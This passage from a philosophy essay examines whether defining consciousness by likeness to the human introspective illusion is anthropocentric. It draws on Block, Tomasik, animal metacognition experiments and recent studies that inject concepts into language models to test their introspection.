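2. It has genuine mental states only if it has phenomenally conscious states.
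3. Introspection presents phenomenally conscious states as they really are.
4. So any system that introspects is aware, through introspection, of its phenomenally conscious states as they really are.

If this argument were right, every introspecting creature would correctly represent some of its states as phenomenal. Kammerer and Frankish reply that many philosophers, including illusionists, deny that mental states require phenomenal consciousness, and that even more reject the idea that introspection presents conscious states as they really are. Anyone who still likes the argument can treat it as a point about words. We can call a state *mental\** if it functions like a mental state but isn't phenomenal, and then study how systems represent states that are mental or mental\*, which would change almost nothing of interest.

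They also argue that introspection can reveal experiences as they really are only if it is a kind of immediate awareness that involves no representation. Otherwise, creatures that could not represent their own states could not be phenomenally conscious, which most people would not accept. But then a "qualiablind" creature could exist, which has phenomenal states and is immediately aware of them but cannot make any judgement about them. Immediate awareness of this kind makes no difference to the study of how minds monitor and control themselves.

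Illusionists who hold the resemblance standard could not use this argument, because they deny that any states are phenomenally conscious. Only a realist could use it in their defense.

The other argument comes from Immanuel Kant's remark that the "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. On this view, a system has genuine mental states only if it can judge "These are my thoughts", which requires the concepts of self and thought. This would rule out every creature that merely senses its own states, and presumably newborn babies. Kammerer and Frankish give the same kind of reply, using the term *mental\*\** for states that function like mental ones but do not require those concepts.

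Changing the word works well for their purpose of keeping a field of research open. It helps the anthropocentrism objection less, because a defender of the resemblance standard can use the new word too. The defender can reply that the neuralist may be conscious\*, but that the standard is about consciousness. Changing the word can't show that consciousness\* matters just as much, so the objectors still have to argue for it.

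### Tomasik's charge of parochialism

Tying consciousness to the human illusion favours one kind of introspection over others, and it favours introspection over everything else a brain does. Tomasik (2014) objects to the second preference in an essay on theories that make self-reflection necessary for consciousness. He asks why such theories single out self-reflection when it is "just one algorithm among many", and he calls it "overly parochial" to exclude all the processing that a sufficiently complex self-reflective process does not notice.

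He explains the preference by saying that people can't help finding self-reflection wherever they look. Imagining an emotion from the inside involves reflecting on it, so every emotion we imagine this way is one that someone is reflecting on. He also cites Susan Blackmore's comparison with a refrigerator light. People who ask themselves whether they are conscious now always find that they are, just as the light is always on when someone opens the door to check.

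Tomasik then imagines invisible ghosts with minds like ours, who suffer when we wear green hats and are happy when we wear red ones. He argues that once we learned of them, we should change our hats, even though we could never feel what the ghosts feel. He thinks the unnoticed processes in our own brains are in a similar position. Before neuroscience, people could know only about the processes they could introspect, so it was natural to care only about those. He compares this to a drunkard who searches for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is there. Neuroscience, like sunrise in the analogy, now lets us look elsewhere.

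We would care about the ghosts because their minds are just like ours, presumably including their self-reflection. So the example shows that something can matter when *we* have no introspective access to it, but not that it can matter when nobody does.

Tomasik comes closer to this with a point from the researcher Carl Shulman. In Shulman's example, sleeping in a certain place is strongly rewarding for a person who never notices the reward, and this makes her want very much to sleep there. Shulman would not call her desire a mistake just because she never noticed the reward. So an unnoticed process can at least shape what a person wants.

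Tomasik also thinks that self-reflection would look simple and uninspiring up close, much like the brain's other processing. He suspects people who give it a special status of a hidden dualism, as though something extra appeared whenever the brain noticed itself. This suspicion is fair to some realists but less fair to illusionists, who deny that anything extra appears. They may single out the illusion because it makes people believe in consciousness, even if the processing behind it resembles the rest of what the brain does.

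He also challenges anyone who thinks self-reflection is special. If a mind becomes conscious when something represents its states, would a fish become conscious if scientists monitored its brain closely enough? Signals from a scanner are information processing, just like signals between neurons. Kammerer and Frankish's definition suggests an answer, because the scientists' knowledge of the fish's brain does not normally help the fish control its behavior. This reason for treating a creature's self-monitoring as special doesn't refer to humans, and it applies to the neuralist and the controller as much as to us.

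Tomasik's charge goes further than the numbered argument and could undermine it. If self-reflection is just one process among many, it may be parochial to give extra weight to the aliens' rich self-models. The objectors could reply that they are asking only for consistency, meaning that if self-models make beings conscious, rich alien self-models should count as human ones do. Tomasik still treats self-reflection as one consideration among many, grants that the sophisticated kind is rather distinctive among physical processes, and admits that his views vacillate.

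### Block's Martians

A similar complaint is older than illusionism. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects. On their view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes distress and avoidance. They accused physicalists who identified pain with a brain state of excluding creatures without brains. In the 1970s, the philosopher Ned Block turned this accusation against the functionalists in *Troubles with Functionalism*. He called a theory chauvinist if it falsely denies mental properties to systems that have them, and liberal if it falsely attributes them to systems that don't.

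Block directed the charge of chauvinism mainly at the view that mental states are the states that human scientific psychology describes. He imagines that humans meet Martians and get to know them well through trade and through each other's journals, novels and films. Psychologists from both sides then discover that the two kinds of mind work very differently underneath. One might use a lot of memory to save on computation, while the other does the reverse, or one might have many capacities built in that the other has to learn. Block thinks that in many versions of this story it would be clear that the Martians think, desire and enjoy things, and that denying it would be "crude human chauvinism". In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he says the same about denying that such Martians are intelligent.

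Block suggests that a mind may have to resemble a human one for us to recognise it, but not for it to exist. The resemblance standard doesn't separate these two requirements. We may well need an alien to be somewhat like us before we can tell that it has a self-model, but it doesn't follow that this likeness makes it conscious.

His argument does not transfer directly to illusionism. Chauvinism in his sense is a mistake about the facts, since the Martians really enjoy the films. If enjoyment is a functional state, an illusionist can agree that they enjoy the films and still say that they are barely conscious because they lack the human illusion. If consciousness is defined as likeness to that illusion, no fact about the Martians' consciousness contradicts this claim. An objector therefore has to argue that the definition is arbitrary, not that it gives false results.

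Block's example also depends on likeness to humans. His Martians seem to have minds because they act so much like us, down to their taste in films. If they communicated through magnetic fields and showed no interest in anything humans make, many readers would be less sure. Block knows that behaviour can be a parochial test too. Functionalists often describe behaviour in terms of arm and leg movements, which he points out would exclude intelligent creatures shaped like snakes.

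Block considers whether a "universal psychology" covering all minds could solve the problem, but doubts that anyone can know yet whether such a science is possible. Psychologists would have to start from an intuitive judgement about which creatures have minds, and their theory would depend partly on which creatures they happened to discover first. He also doubts that a functionalist can avoid chauvinism without becoming too liberal. Anyone who replaces the resemblance standard will face the same danger.

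### Is there any other support for the ranking?

Ye (2025), in *Anthropocentrism*, argues that consciousness researchers must start from the human case but can do so without treating it as a template. In what Ye calls explicit pernicious anthropocentrism, researchers assume that human consciousness is the definitive example, pick out its traits and conclude that every conscious being must have them. They have no independent reason for choosing those traits, and they then refuse to revise the list.

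Ye names the higher-order theories of Peter Carruthers and David Rosenthal as examples. This seems too harsh on Rosenthal, who argues that many animals have the required thoughts about their own states. The description fits the resemblance standard better, though not perfectly. Its defenders can decide to use the word "consciousness" only for beings that have the human illusion, rather than *infer* that the illusion is necessary, but they still need a reason for that decision.

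Using humans as the starting point for a scale of consciousness is different from using them as a template. If a king defines the foot as the length of his own foot, the unit comes from one man's body but still measures everyone fairly, and an elephant's foot can turn out to be longer than the king's. If he instead scored feet by how closely they resembled his, the elephant would score very badly, and the scores would not measure length. A scale for consciousness could likewise start with humans and still allow other beings to score higher, which the resemblance standard does not.

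Realists can also argue that humans would be implausibly lucky if aliens behaved in sophisticated ways but only humans were conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober make this argument in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They conclude that we should assume such aliens are conscious, but make an exception for machines that people design to mimic the signs of consciousness. In their 2026 draft *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel assume very conservatively that at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species have existed or will exist in the observable universe, or one for every billion galaxies. They accept that *humanlike* consciousness may require a body made of the same materials as ours, but say that this tells us little about other kinds of consciousness.

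Defenders of the resemblance standard can't make that distinction, because they hold that to be conscious is to be humanlike. They also don't need luck to explain why humans would come top of a scale that measures likeness to humans, just as no one needs luck to explain why the king's foot was exactly one foot long. This protects the standard from the argument about luck, but it also means that we can learn nothing from our high score except that we resemble ourselves.

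Geoffrey Lee's *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (2012) supports the objectors more directly. Lee argues that if consciousness is just a complex physical or functional property, it is probably not uniquely significant. Other properties with a similar role could be just as significant, and an alien might have one of them without being conscious in our sense. Lee is not an illusionist and assumes that people really are conscious, but his reasoning seems to apply to illusionists too, since they also think there are only physical and functional facts to consider. If the human illusion is one complicated functional state among many, it would be surprising if it were the only one of its kind that mattered.

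The same reasoning limits what the objectors can claim. Lee imagines people whose word "conscious" works much like ours, except that it narrowly excludes lobsters, while ours narrowly includes them. On the view Lee develops, their concept may be as reasonable as ours, and they may not be missing anything important, contrary to common sense. But then the concept the resemblance standard defines may also be as reasonable as its rivals. The objectors could still say that its ranking has no special authority, but not that it is wrong.

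Derek Parfit, whom Lee discusses, imagined an injured alien that wriggles vigorously. He could not believe that "It is in great pain" and "It is unconscious" could be two descriptions of the same situation. An illusionist can partly agree. It is a question of fact whether the injury has seized the alien's attention, disrupted its plans and left it desperate for relief, and the answer does not depend on how closely the alien's picture of its own mind resembles ours.

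## What is known of self-monitoring in animals and machines

The neuralist, the controller and the aliens who read their minds like gauges are all imaginary. If every real creature either monitored its own mind in roughly the human way or didn't monitor it at all, the resemblance standard would rarely go wrong in practice, whatever it implied about imaginary ones. So it matters whether any animal or machine has a rich self-model unlike ours.

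### Animals that can decline a test

Animals can't describe their states of mind, so psychologists give them a reason to act differently when they are unsure. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes a pioneering experiment in which the psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin named Natua to choose one lever after a low sound and another after a high one. A correct answer earned a fish. Some sounds were hard to classify, so Smith added a third lever, which replaced the trial with an easier one. Natua learned to use it, mostly for the hard sounds.

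Natua might simply have learned that middling sounds go with the third lever. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton reported an experiment on two rhesus monkeys that avoids this problem. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test or skip it. If it took the test, it got a peanut for picking the right picture and nothing for picking a wrong one. Skipping always earned a less appealing food pellet. The monkey had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so it couldn't be reacting to how hard they looked. On some trials Hampton removed the option to skip. Both monkeys were more accurate on the tests they had chosen than on those they had to take, which would not happen if they skipped at random. They also skipped more often when Hampton had shown them no picture at all.

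In other versions, animals bet on their answers and lose out if they bet when uncertain. According to Kammerer and Frankish, researchers have studied apes, monkeys, dolphins, rats, cats and pigeons in these ways. Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection has three conditions, which concern its target, its representational nature and its use in controlling behaviour. Englund and Beran, in *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, suggest that the existing data meet two of them.

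### An explanation without self-representation

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that such results do not require an animal to represent its own mind. On his reading, a hard sound gives Natua weak and equal inclinations towards two of the levers, so the third becomes the most attractive option. Carruthers adds a "gatekeeping" mechanism, which holds an animal back when its inclinations are closely matched and prompts it to look again or try something else. On this account, Natua is uncertain and acts on its uncertainty but need not represent it, just as a hungry animal can look for food without thinking about its hunger.

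This reading can also explain the choices of Hampton's monkeys. A strong memory of the picture draws a monkey to the test, and a weak memory or none draws it to the pellet, whether or not the monkey represents itself as remembering.

Applied consistently, however, the same reasoning would rule out some of what people count as human self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research showing that people's judgements about their own memories can rest on shallow cues, such as familiarity, rather than access to the memory itself. A person who feels sure of knowing an actor's name may be relying on much the same kind of signal as the monkey.

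Browning and Veit give an example that comes closer to a report. In the early 1990s, researchers trained pigs to press a lever to indicate that they were anxious. Browning and Veit write that the pigs could do this whether the anxiety came from a drug, an unfamiliar object or the expectation of an electric shock. These situations have little in common outside the pig, so the pig must be responding to something inside it.

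Someone who shares Carruthers's doubts can reply that the anxiety itself triggers the lever press, just as a sound does for Natua. Whether this explanation excludes introspection depends on what it takes to represent a state. For Kammerer and Frankish, it might be enough for the pig to have an internal signal that only marks the state as one it has been in before, and that it can use to choose a lever.

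Even if the pigs and monkeys do introspect, the experiments establish only that they can distinguish a few of their own states, such as being anxious or not, or being likely to remember something or not. The experiments may show that self-monitoring can exist without human ideas about the mind, but they don't show that any animal has a *rich* self-model of a different kind. Whether the animals are conscious of what they monitor is a further question. Comstock (2019), in *What do we need to know to know that animals are conscious*, rejects equating metacognition with Carruthers's gatekeeping mechanism. Comstock proposes to define conscious metacognition, devise a test for it in humans, and then apply the test to animals. This is a sensible way to start, but it could make humans the standard again if the test detects only the human form of metacognition.

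### Chimpanzees and octopuses

Chimpanzees may have a self-model that differs from ours. Kammerer and Frankish start from research that suggested chimpanzees can represent another individual as seeing a banana, knowing where it is or wanting one that is present, all of which are relations to real things. But chimpanzees did not seem able to represent another individual as believing something false or wanting something that wasn't there. To do that, they would have to represent a mental state as having content that may not match the world.

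If chimpanzees apply these ideas to themselves, they would introspect their states as relational but not intentional. A chimpanzee might represent itself as seeing the banana, but not as having a belief about the banana that could be wrong. On the crude five-point score from the last section, it would share direction of fit and relationality with humans but lack intentionality. Kammerer and Frankish leave the other two features open, so the chimpanzee would score between two and four.

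Later evidence challenges the supposed limit. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed films to great apes and tracked their eyes. When an actor falsely believed that something was in a particular place, the apes tended to look there in anticipation. Kammerer and Frankish acknowledge in a footnote that chimpanzees may therefore represent false beliefs in certain settings. A sceptic could say that the apes merely expect the actor to search where the actor last saw the thing. In any case, anticipating another's mistake doesn't show that an ape can think of its own beliefs as possibly mistaken. The purely relational repertoire remains a possible form of introspection, but it is uncertain whether chimpanzees have it.

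An octopus would be a better test than a chimpanzee of how varied introspection can be. If chimpanzees introspect, they may have inherited the ability from an ancestor they share with us, so any similarity to human introspection would be unsurprising. Introspection in an octopus would more likely have evolved separately, in a nervous system spread through its arms. Kammerer and Frankish suggest that even a simple self-monitoring mechanism in an octopus could give theorists new components for models of more complex mechanisms.

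Browning and Veit warn, however, that complex cognition takes a lot of resources and is often unnecessary, so researchers should ask what a species would gain from it. They suggest that social animals might need different capacities from solitary ones. Most octopuses live alone, so they would gain little from telling others how they feel, but they might still benefit from keeping track of what each arm is doing. This is speculation, and the octopus is so far only a promising animal in which to look for self-monitoring.

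### Planting concepts in a language model

Machines allow more direct experiments, because researchers can change a machine's internal state and see whether its reports change too. A language model processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first published by Anthropic in 2025, planted concepts in these activations and asked the models whether they noticed.

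To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. If **v** is the resulting pattern and **h** the activations at some layer, the injection replaces **h** with

**h** + α**v**

where α sets the strength. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly. This rules out the possibility that the model noticed itself writing about bread and drew the obvious conclusion.

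At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. So the model's answer seems to depend on some trace of its earlier state, although that trace can make the answer wrong.

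Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that the experiments do not address whether the models have subjective experience. The experiments also do not directly show that the models represent their own state rather than react to it.

### What the models detect

Later experiments have tried to explain these successes. An injection may just push a model towards answering "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this bias in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Injections made it as inclined to say that humans can breathe underwater as to say that it had detected a thought. But the model also did well on questions where a bias towards "yes" would not help. When a concept was injected into one of ten sentences, the model identified the sentence correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When two sentences received injections of different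 strengths, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model was sensitive only to injections in its early layers.

A model may also detect a disturbance without identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had some access to the injected concept, its mistakes should have resembled that concept.

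Even at one of the better settings, Qwen sometimes made absurd claims under injection. For example, 29% of the time it reported feeling as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think it detects injections, because it reported them more often than it made any of these false claims. They compare this ability to an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something unusual has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation. If they are right, Qwen's ability may be more like human introspection than one would expect.

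Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect anything specifically internal. They added trials that left the activations unaltered but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had seemed to detect injections often described these trials as injections too. Llama 3.1 70B could barely tell the two apart even when it had a separate answer for each. The models may only register that something is odd, wherever it comes from. Singh and colleagues compare this with the dispute about animals, where critics also explained apparent self-monitoring in first-order terms. They point out that a simple program could accurately announce "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, without monitoring its state as such.

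Reports alone can't settle this, but researchers can also trace the mechanism in a machine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a two-stage circuit in the model Gemma 3 27B. By default, one set of features produces the answer "no". Another set, in earlier layers, responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The circuit is absent before the model is trained to be an assistant. It does more than push the model generally towards "yes", but it is closer to detecting that something is wrong than to representing a mind in detail.

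### A machine that reports on its own wiring

All of these experiments asked models about "thoughts", which is a human way to divide up a mind. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, instead trained models to report internal states that have no human counterpart. Many language models contain sets of smaller networks called experts, and a router in each layer selects which experts to use for each piece of text. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The text doesn't reveal the answer, and a random guess in a layer with 256 experts would be right once in 256 tries. Other questions asked how uncertain the model had been about the next word, or at which layer it had settled on its prediction.

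The models learned to answer most but not all kinds of question, with varying accuracy. When training changed which experts the router chose, the models mostly reported the new choice, so they had not simply memorised a list of answers. When two experts were almost tied, a model could name one of the two but could only guess which the router had chosen.

These models are the nearest thing so far to real neuralists, since they describe their states in terms of their own machinery. But Geiping compares the ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and deliberately distinguishes it from introspection. It is doubtful whether the choice of an expert is a mental state at all, and Geiping did not show that the models use this knowledge for anything except answering questions. Their self-model is different from ours but not yet rich.

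As a side effect, the training led the models to claim fewer human attributes, such as ones that require a body. They had gained accurate knowledge of themselves but sounded slightly less human, so they would have scored lower on a standard based on how closely their self-descriptions resembled ours.

### Human talk without the human mechanism

A machine can also give a human-sounding account of its own reasoning that doesn't match what it did. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

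People also misdescribe how they think, so the error alone does not distinguish the model from them. But the model's account came from its training text, which contains many human explanations of carrying the 1 and no descriptions of the method the model had developed for itself. The account would have been correct for many of the people who wrote that text.

The same could happen with reports of experience. People have written a great deal about private feelings that words can't capture, and a model trained on this writing can produce more of it. Comșa (2026) notes in *AI and Consciousness* that one can explain such reports as role-playing a conscious human, without supposing any experience behind them. Sometimes the imitation is obvious, as when a model's account of how it wrote something includes reading the text aloud to check its flow.

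Any standard of consciousness that relies on reports therefore has a second fault. Besides underrating beings whose accounts of themselves sound unlike ours, it overrates imitators whose accounts sound like ours. A language model with no introspection could describe the redness of red as well as a poet can, and would score higher than the aliens with their gauges.

Developers can shift the score in either direction. Comșa quotes a model that flatly denied having a subjective inner life, and thinks this answer probably resulted from its training, not a genuine self-assessment. A model's reports can also depend on what it has just read. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that usually denied that anyone had injected a concept. These denials were misleading, because the model's internal activity carried clear signs of the injection. After the model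 read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

A defender of the resemblance standard can answer that the standard concerns the introspective illusion, not talk about it. A model that merely repeats human phrases doesn't misrepresent its own states, because it doesn't represent them at all. This is a good answer, because the standard then need not count a chatbot as conscious just for talking like a person. But the answer also makes the standard much harder to apply. Human reports are useful evidence of the illusion because we can assume that people have similar minds. Without that assumption, we have to find out whether a report depends on the state it describes.

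Lindsey's experiments suggest a way to test whether a model has the human illusion. If it does, changing its internal states should systematically change its descriptions of how they feel. So far, the experiments have confirmed only that a model can sometimes detect an injection and name the injected concept. When Claude added that an injected thought felt "overly intense", Lindsey could not verify the description and thought it might be an embellishment. So there is no good evidence yet that any language model has the illusion, but we cannot rule out that one could acquire it if training on human text led it to represent its own states in human terms.

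### Measuring introspection without a human template

An accurate self-report may not come from introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model's apparent knowledge of its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever the setting, and a different model that read the same text guessed just as well. A useful check on supposed self-knowledge is therefore whether an outsider with the same evidence could do equally well.

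The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming recommends, in *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), measures that separate introspective capacity from response biases and first-order processes. To see why bias matters, suppose that two monkeys each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and can bet on their answers:

| | Bets on its 70 right answers | Bets on its 30 wrong answers | Difference |
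|---|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 63 (90%) | 27 (90%) | 0 points |
| Second monkey | 49 (70%) | 6 (20%) | 50 points |

Of two monkeys that bet on their answers, one may bet more often but be just as likely to bet when it is wrong as when it is right. The other may bet less often but be much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Fleming (2023) calls this ability metacognitive sensitivity. It requires neither language nor a concept of a mind, so researchers can measure it in very different systems. Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke's *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* applies an established procedure for studying uncertainty to learning agents of the kind used to play games and to models that process both images and text.

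First-order ability can distort comparisons of self-monitoring, because it is easier to tell right answers from wrong ones when the task is easy. Psychologists correct for this with two numbers. The first, d′, measures how well a subject tells the stimuli apart. The second, meta-d′, is the d′ an ideal observer would need to bet on its answers as well as the subject does. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, and the subject's bets use only part of the information behind its answers.

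A high ratio still wouldn't refute Carruthers, since good bets could come from the strength of the first-order evidence alone. To address this, Browning and Veit propose using many independent tests that rely on different senses and background assumptions. A critic can usually find a first-order explanation for one result, but such explanations become less plausible if every test needs a new one. For machines, Browning and Veit suggest asking what kinds of introspection would be useful given the system's design. They also warn that a machine could match human performance on a test while working in a completely different way.

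Tests of confidence are also biased, because they measure a kind of self-knowledge that humans already know they have. A creature could be bad at judging its own accuracy but know exactly how much energy each of its thoughts was using. To discover this, researchers would have to start with how the creature works and what it needs to keep track of, as Geiping did by basing the questions on the model's architecture. Asking the same models only about their confidence or feelings would not have revealed what the models had learned about their routers.

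## The reply that the concept of consciousness comes from human cases

Someone who holds the resemblance standard may think these measurements are irrelevant, even if Geiping's models have a lot of information about their routers. People invented the word "conscious" to talk about what happens in themselves when they see, hurt and dream, so perhaps humans ought to set the standard.

This reply could mean any of three things:

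- "Conscious" means whatever we point to in our own case.
- We can find out what consciousness is only by studying humans first and applying the results to other beings afterwards.
- If there are no phenomenal facts, likeness to humans is all that "conscious" could track.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

### Pointing at a pain

People can talk about a thing before they know what it is. Muehlhauser reports that when he finally felt the pain in his ankle, his reaction was "whatever this is, I sure hope nothing like it happens to fish!" Dung turns this reaction into an argument. If my foot hurts, I judge roughly that whatever this is, it is really bad, and I infer that it would be bad for other beings too. The word "this" picks out the pain by pointing at it, without describing it. So my judgement is about that pain, whether the pain turns out to be a phenomenal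 state or a functional state that I misrepresent.

Dung uses the argument to show that illusionists can still think that pain is bad. By the same reasoning, they can keep using the word "conscious", since they can point to their own experiences without believing in phenomenal properties.

But a person with a sore ankle points at the pain, not at the impression that the pain is private and impossible to describe. What we use to point at a thing need not be part of that thing. To get from pointing to the resemblance standard, a defender must also claim that the mistaken impression is part of what we point at.

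The origin of a word does not settle what it covers. From 1889 to 1960, the metre was defined as the length of a metal bar in a vault just outside Paris, but a two-metre plank in Peru needed no connection to France, and it would have been just as long if the bar had never existed.

A defender can object that length is a bad comparison. Length has a nature that doesn't depend on the metre bar in Paris, which only supplied a unit, so anyone can compare the lengths of two planks without the bar. If consciousness has no such nature, it may be more like being chic. Suppose that "chic" simply means "pleasing to fashionable Parisians". Then a Peruvian hat is chic only insofar as it pleases them, and there is no further fact about whether it is chic that they could get wrong.

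Illusionists deny that there are any phenomenal properties, so they also deny that such properties have a nature for us to discover. But they don't deny that the states we point to have such a nature. Unlike whether something is chic, whether an injury has captured a creature's attention and left it desperate for relief doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Pointing therefore picks out something with a nature of its own, but it could be picking out any of several such things.

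### What "this" includes

Here are three things that Muehlhauser's "this" might refer to:

| What "this" might pick out | Who else would have it |
|---|---|
| A state that seizes attention and creates a desire for relief, whatever it is made of | Many animals, perhaps including octopuses, and possibly aliens |
| A state of that kind in a mammalian brain | Other mammals |
| A state of that kind, together with the impression that it has a private, indescribable feel | Other adult humans, and any other being with the illusion |

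An adult human who notices a pain normally has all three, so pointing at the pain doesn't establish which one the word "conscious" should refer to.

Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, raises a similar problem for type-B materialists, who believe that experiences are real and physical but that nobody could work this out just by analysing concepts. Birch argues that if they are right, the concept of phenomenal consciousness could refer equally well to a property of neurons that only mammals have or to a much more widespread high-level functional property.

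If the concept of consciousness doesn't determine whether it refers to the neuronal property or the functional one, it leaves open whether whole groups of animals are conscious, including birds, fish, insects and octopuses. This is more serious than ordinary vagueness. The layered cortex of mammals evolved gradually, so some ancestors of mammals presumably had a borderline case of it, and a theory of consciousness that refers to the cortex will have borderline cases too, which Birch considers tolerable.

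Birch describes a 2021 study in which Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injured spot, but not after a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid the chamber where they had received the acid and to prefer the one where they had received the anaesthetic. The octopuses probably had "this" if the word means a state that demands attention and relief, but no experiment on an octopus could find it if the word means something that only mammalian neurons can do.

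Birch sets illusionism aside. But illusionists who define "conscious" by pointing face the same problem, because they too think the states they point to are physical and functional.

Defining consciousness by example works a little better when the definition includes negative examples. Muehlhauser's definition, adapted from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, has positive examples such as emotions and dreams, and negative ones such as the release of growth hormone, knowledge that a person has but isn't using, and reactions to images that the person can't consciously see. Consciousness is then the most obvious thing that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. This excludes very broad readings, such as "any reaction to injury", because Muehlhauser's nervous system was presumably reacting to his ankle injury for five seconds before he felt anything.

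The examples also count somewhat against the narrowest reading. Few dreamers reflect that their dreams have an indescribable feel, though a defender of that reading could say dreamers have this impression without reflecting on it.

But because all these examples come from humans, we can't use them to determine whether it matters that human brains are mammalian. An octopus could help, but anyone who adds it to the positive or negative examples has already decided whether it is conscious. Human bias enters through that decision. People have to start by pointing to their own case and saying "this", but they don't have to interpret the word as narrowly as possible.

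### The aliens coin a word

The aliens who read their own minds like gauges can also define a concept by pointing to their own states. Suppose they attend to those states and agree to call whatever this is "zorn". Then they study humans, who can't say how strong a worry is to the nearest percent and who insist that their states have an inexpressible quality. The aliens conclude that humans are barely zorn, just as human illusionists who hold the resemblance standard conclude that the aliens are barely conscious.

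If each word measures likeness to the species that coined it, both conclusions are true, just as an Italian and a Korean can each correctly call the other a foreigner. A defender of the resemblance standard can accept this. But then the aliens' low score means only that they are unlike humans, which they already knew, so they have no reason to dispute it.

Suppose both words refer to something the two species share, such as having information about one's own states and using it to guide action. The words then mean the same thing, just as different words for water would if both species drank H2O. Humans and aliens can therefore disagree, and whichever species says the other barely has the property is wrong.

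So the resemblance standard is safe from correction only if a low score is no criticism of the aliens. But in ordinary usage, people who wonder whether a bat is conscious don't seem to be asking how human it is. Nagel chose bats partly because they are so unlike us. A defender could reply that people ask about bats in this way only because they believe in phenomenal properties, a belief illusionists consider mistaken. That reply is fair, but it means ordinary usage can't support the defender's narrow reading either, and English speakers have never had to decide what they would say about such aliens.

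### Beginning with humans

Rosenthal defends Dennett's rule that a theory of consciousness must work for humans before researchers apply it to animals. He argues that only the human case can fix what the word "conscious" refers to. Without it, researchers would apply the word to other species from impressions, and might lump together mental properties that have little to do with consciousness or each other. He adds that in any investigation, people should give priority to the cases they understand best.

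The main alternative is to look for behavioural markers of consciousness without relying on a theory. But Rosenthal points out that researchers choose these markers because of what similar behaviour indicates in humans, so this approach also starts with humans. He also thinks that markers can't establish consciousness, because people sometimes react to things they are not aware of seeing. An animal's behaviour may therefore show that it has perceptions and desires without showing that any of them are conscious.

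The philosopher Kristin Andrews prefers to assume by default that animals are conscious and study how their consciousness differs from ours. Rosenthal replies that this takes for granted what researchers are trying to find out. His objection seems right if the question is whether animals are conscious at all, though Andrews's assumption might still help researchers design experiments.

But Rosenthal's rule doesn't support the resemblance standard. He says researchers must be willing to revise their first ideas about even the cases they understand best. The rule also allows very different conclusions about animals. Dennett and Rosenthal both follow it, but Rosenthal thinks Dennett's verdict on animals is probably wrong. Carruthers (2017) also holds in *The problem of animal consciousness* that theorising "must begin from the human case", and he has since concluded that the question about animals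 has no answer.

A theory of human consciousness also doesn't have to mention the illusion. In a typical masking experiment, researchers briefly show people a shape followed by another image, so that people report seeing the shape on some trials but not on others, and then look for what differs in the brain. Someone can report seeing a square without having any opinion about whether seeing it had a private feel. A theory that explains these reports may therefore apply to creatures that have never had the illusion.

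### Veit's objection from biology

Some researchers think that even starting with humans is a mistake. The philosopher Walter Veit holds that consciousness evolved to help animals make difficult trade-offs, such as whether to eat or hide, by letting them compare the options on a common scale of good and bad feelings. He dates its origin to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of animal evolution that began about 540 million years ago. The journal *Adaptive Behavior* published a series of commentaries on this view in 2025 and 2026, along with Veit's replies.

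Veit (2025) replies in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness* that studies of the human immune system produce a theory of the human immune system, not of immune systems in general. Similarly, theorists who rely too heavily on human data may mistake what is unique to human consciousness for what is basic to all consciousness. This mistake seems especially likely under the resemblance standard, because the belief that experience is private and indescribable could easily have arisen late and only in humans. Humphrey would disagree, since he thinks the illusion is useful enough for natural selection to have refined it in other animals too.

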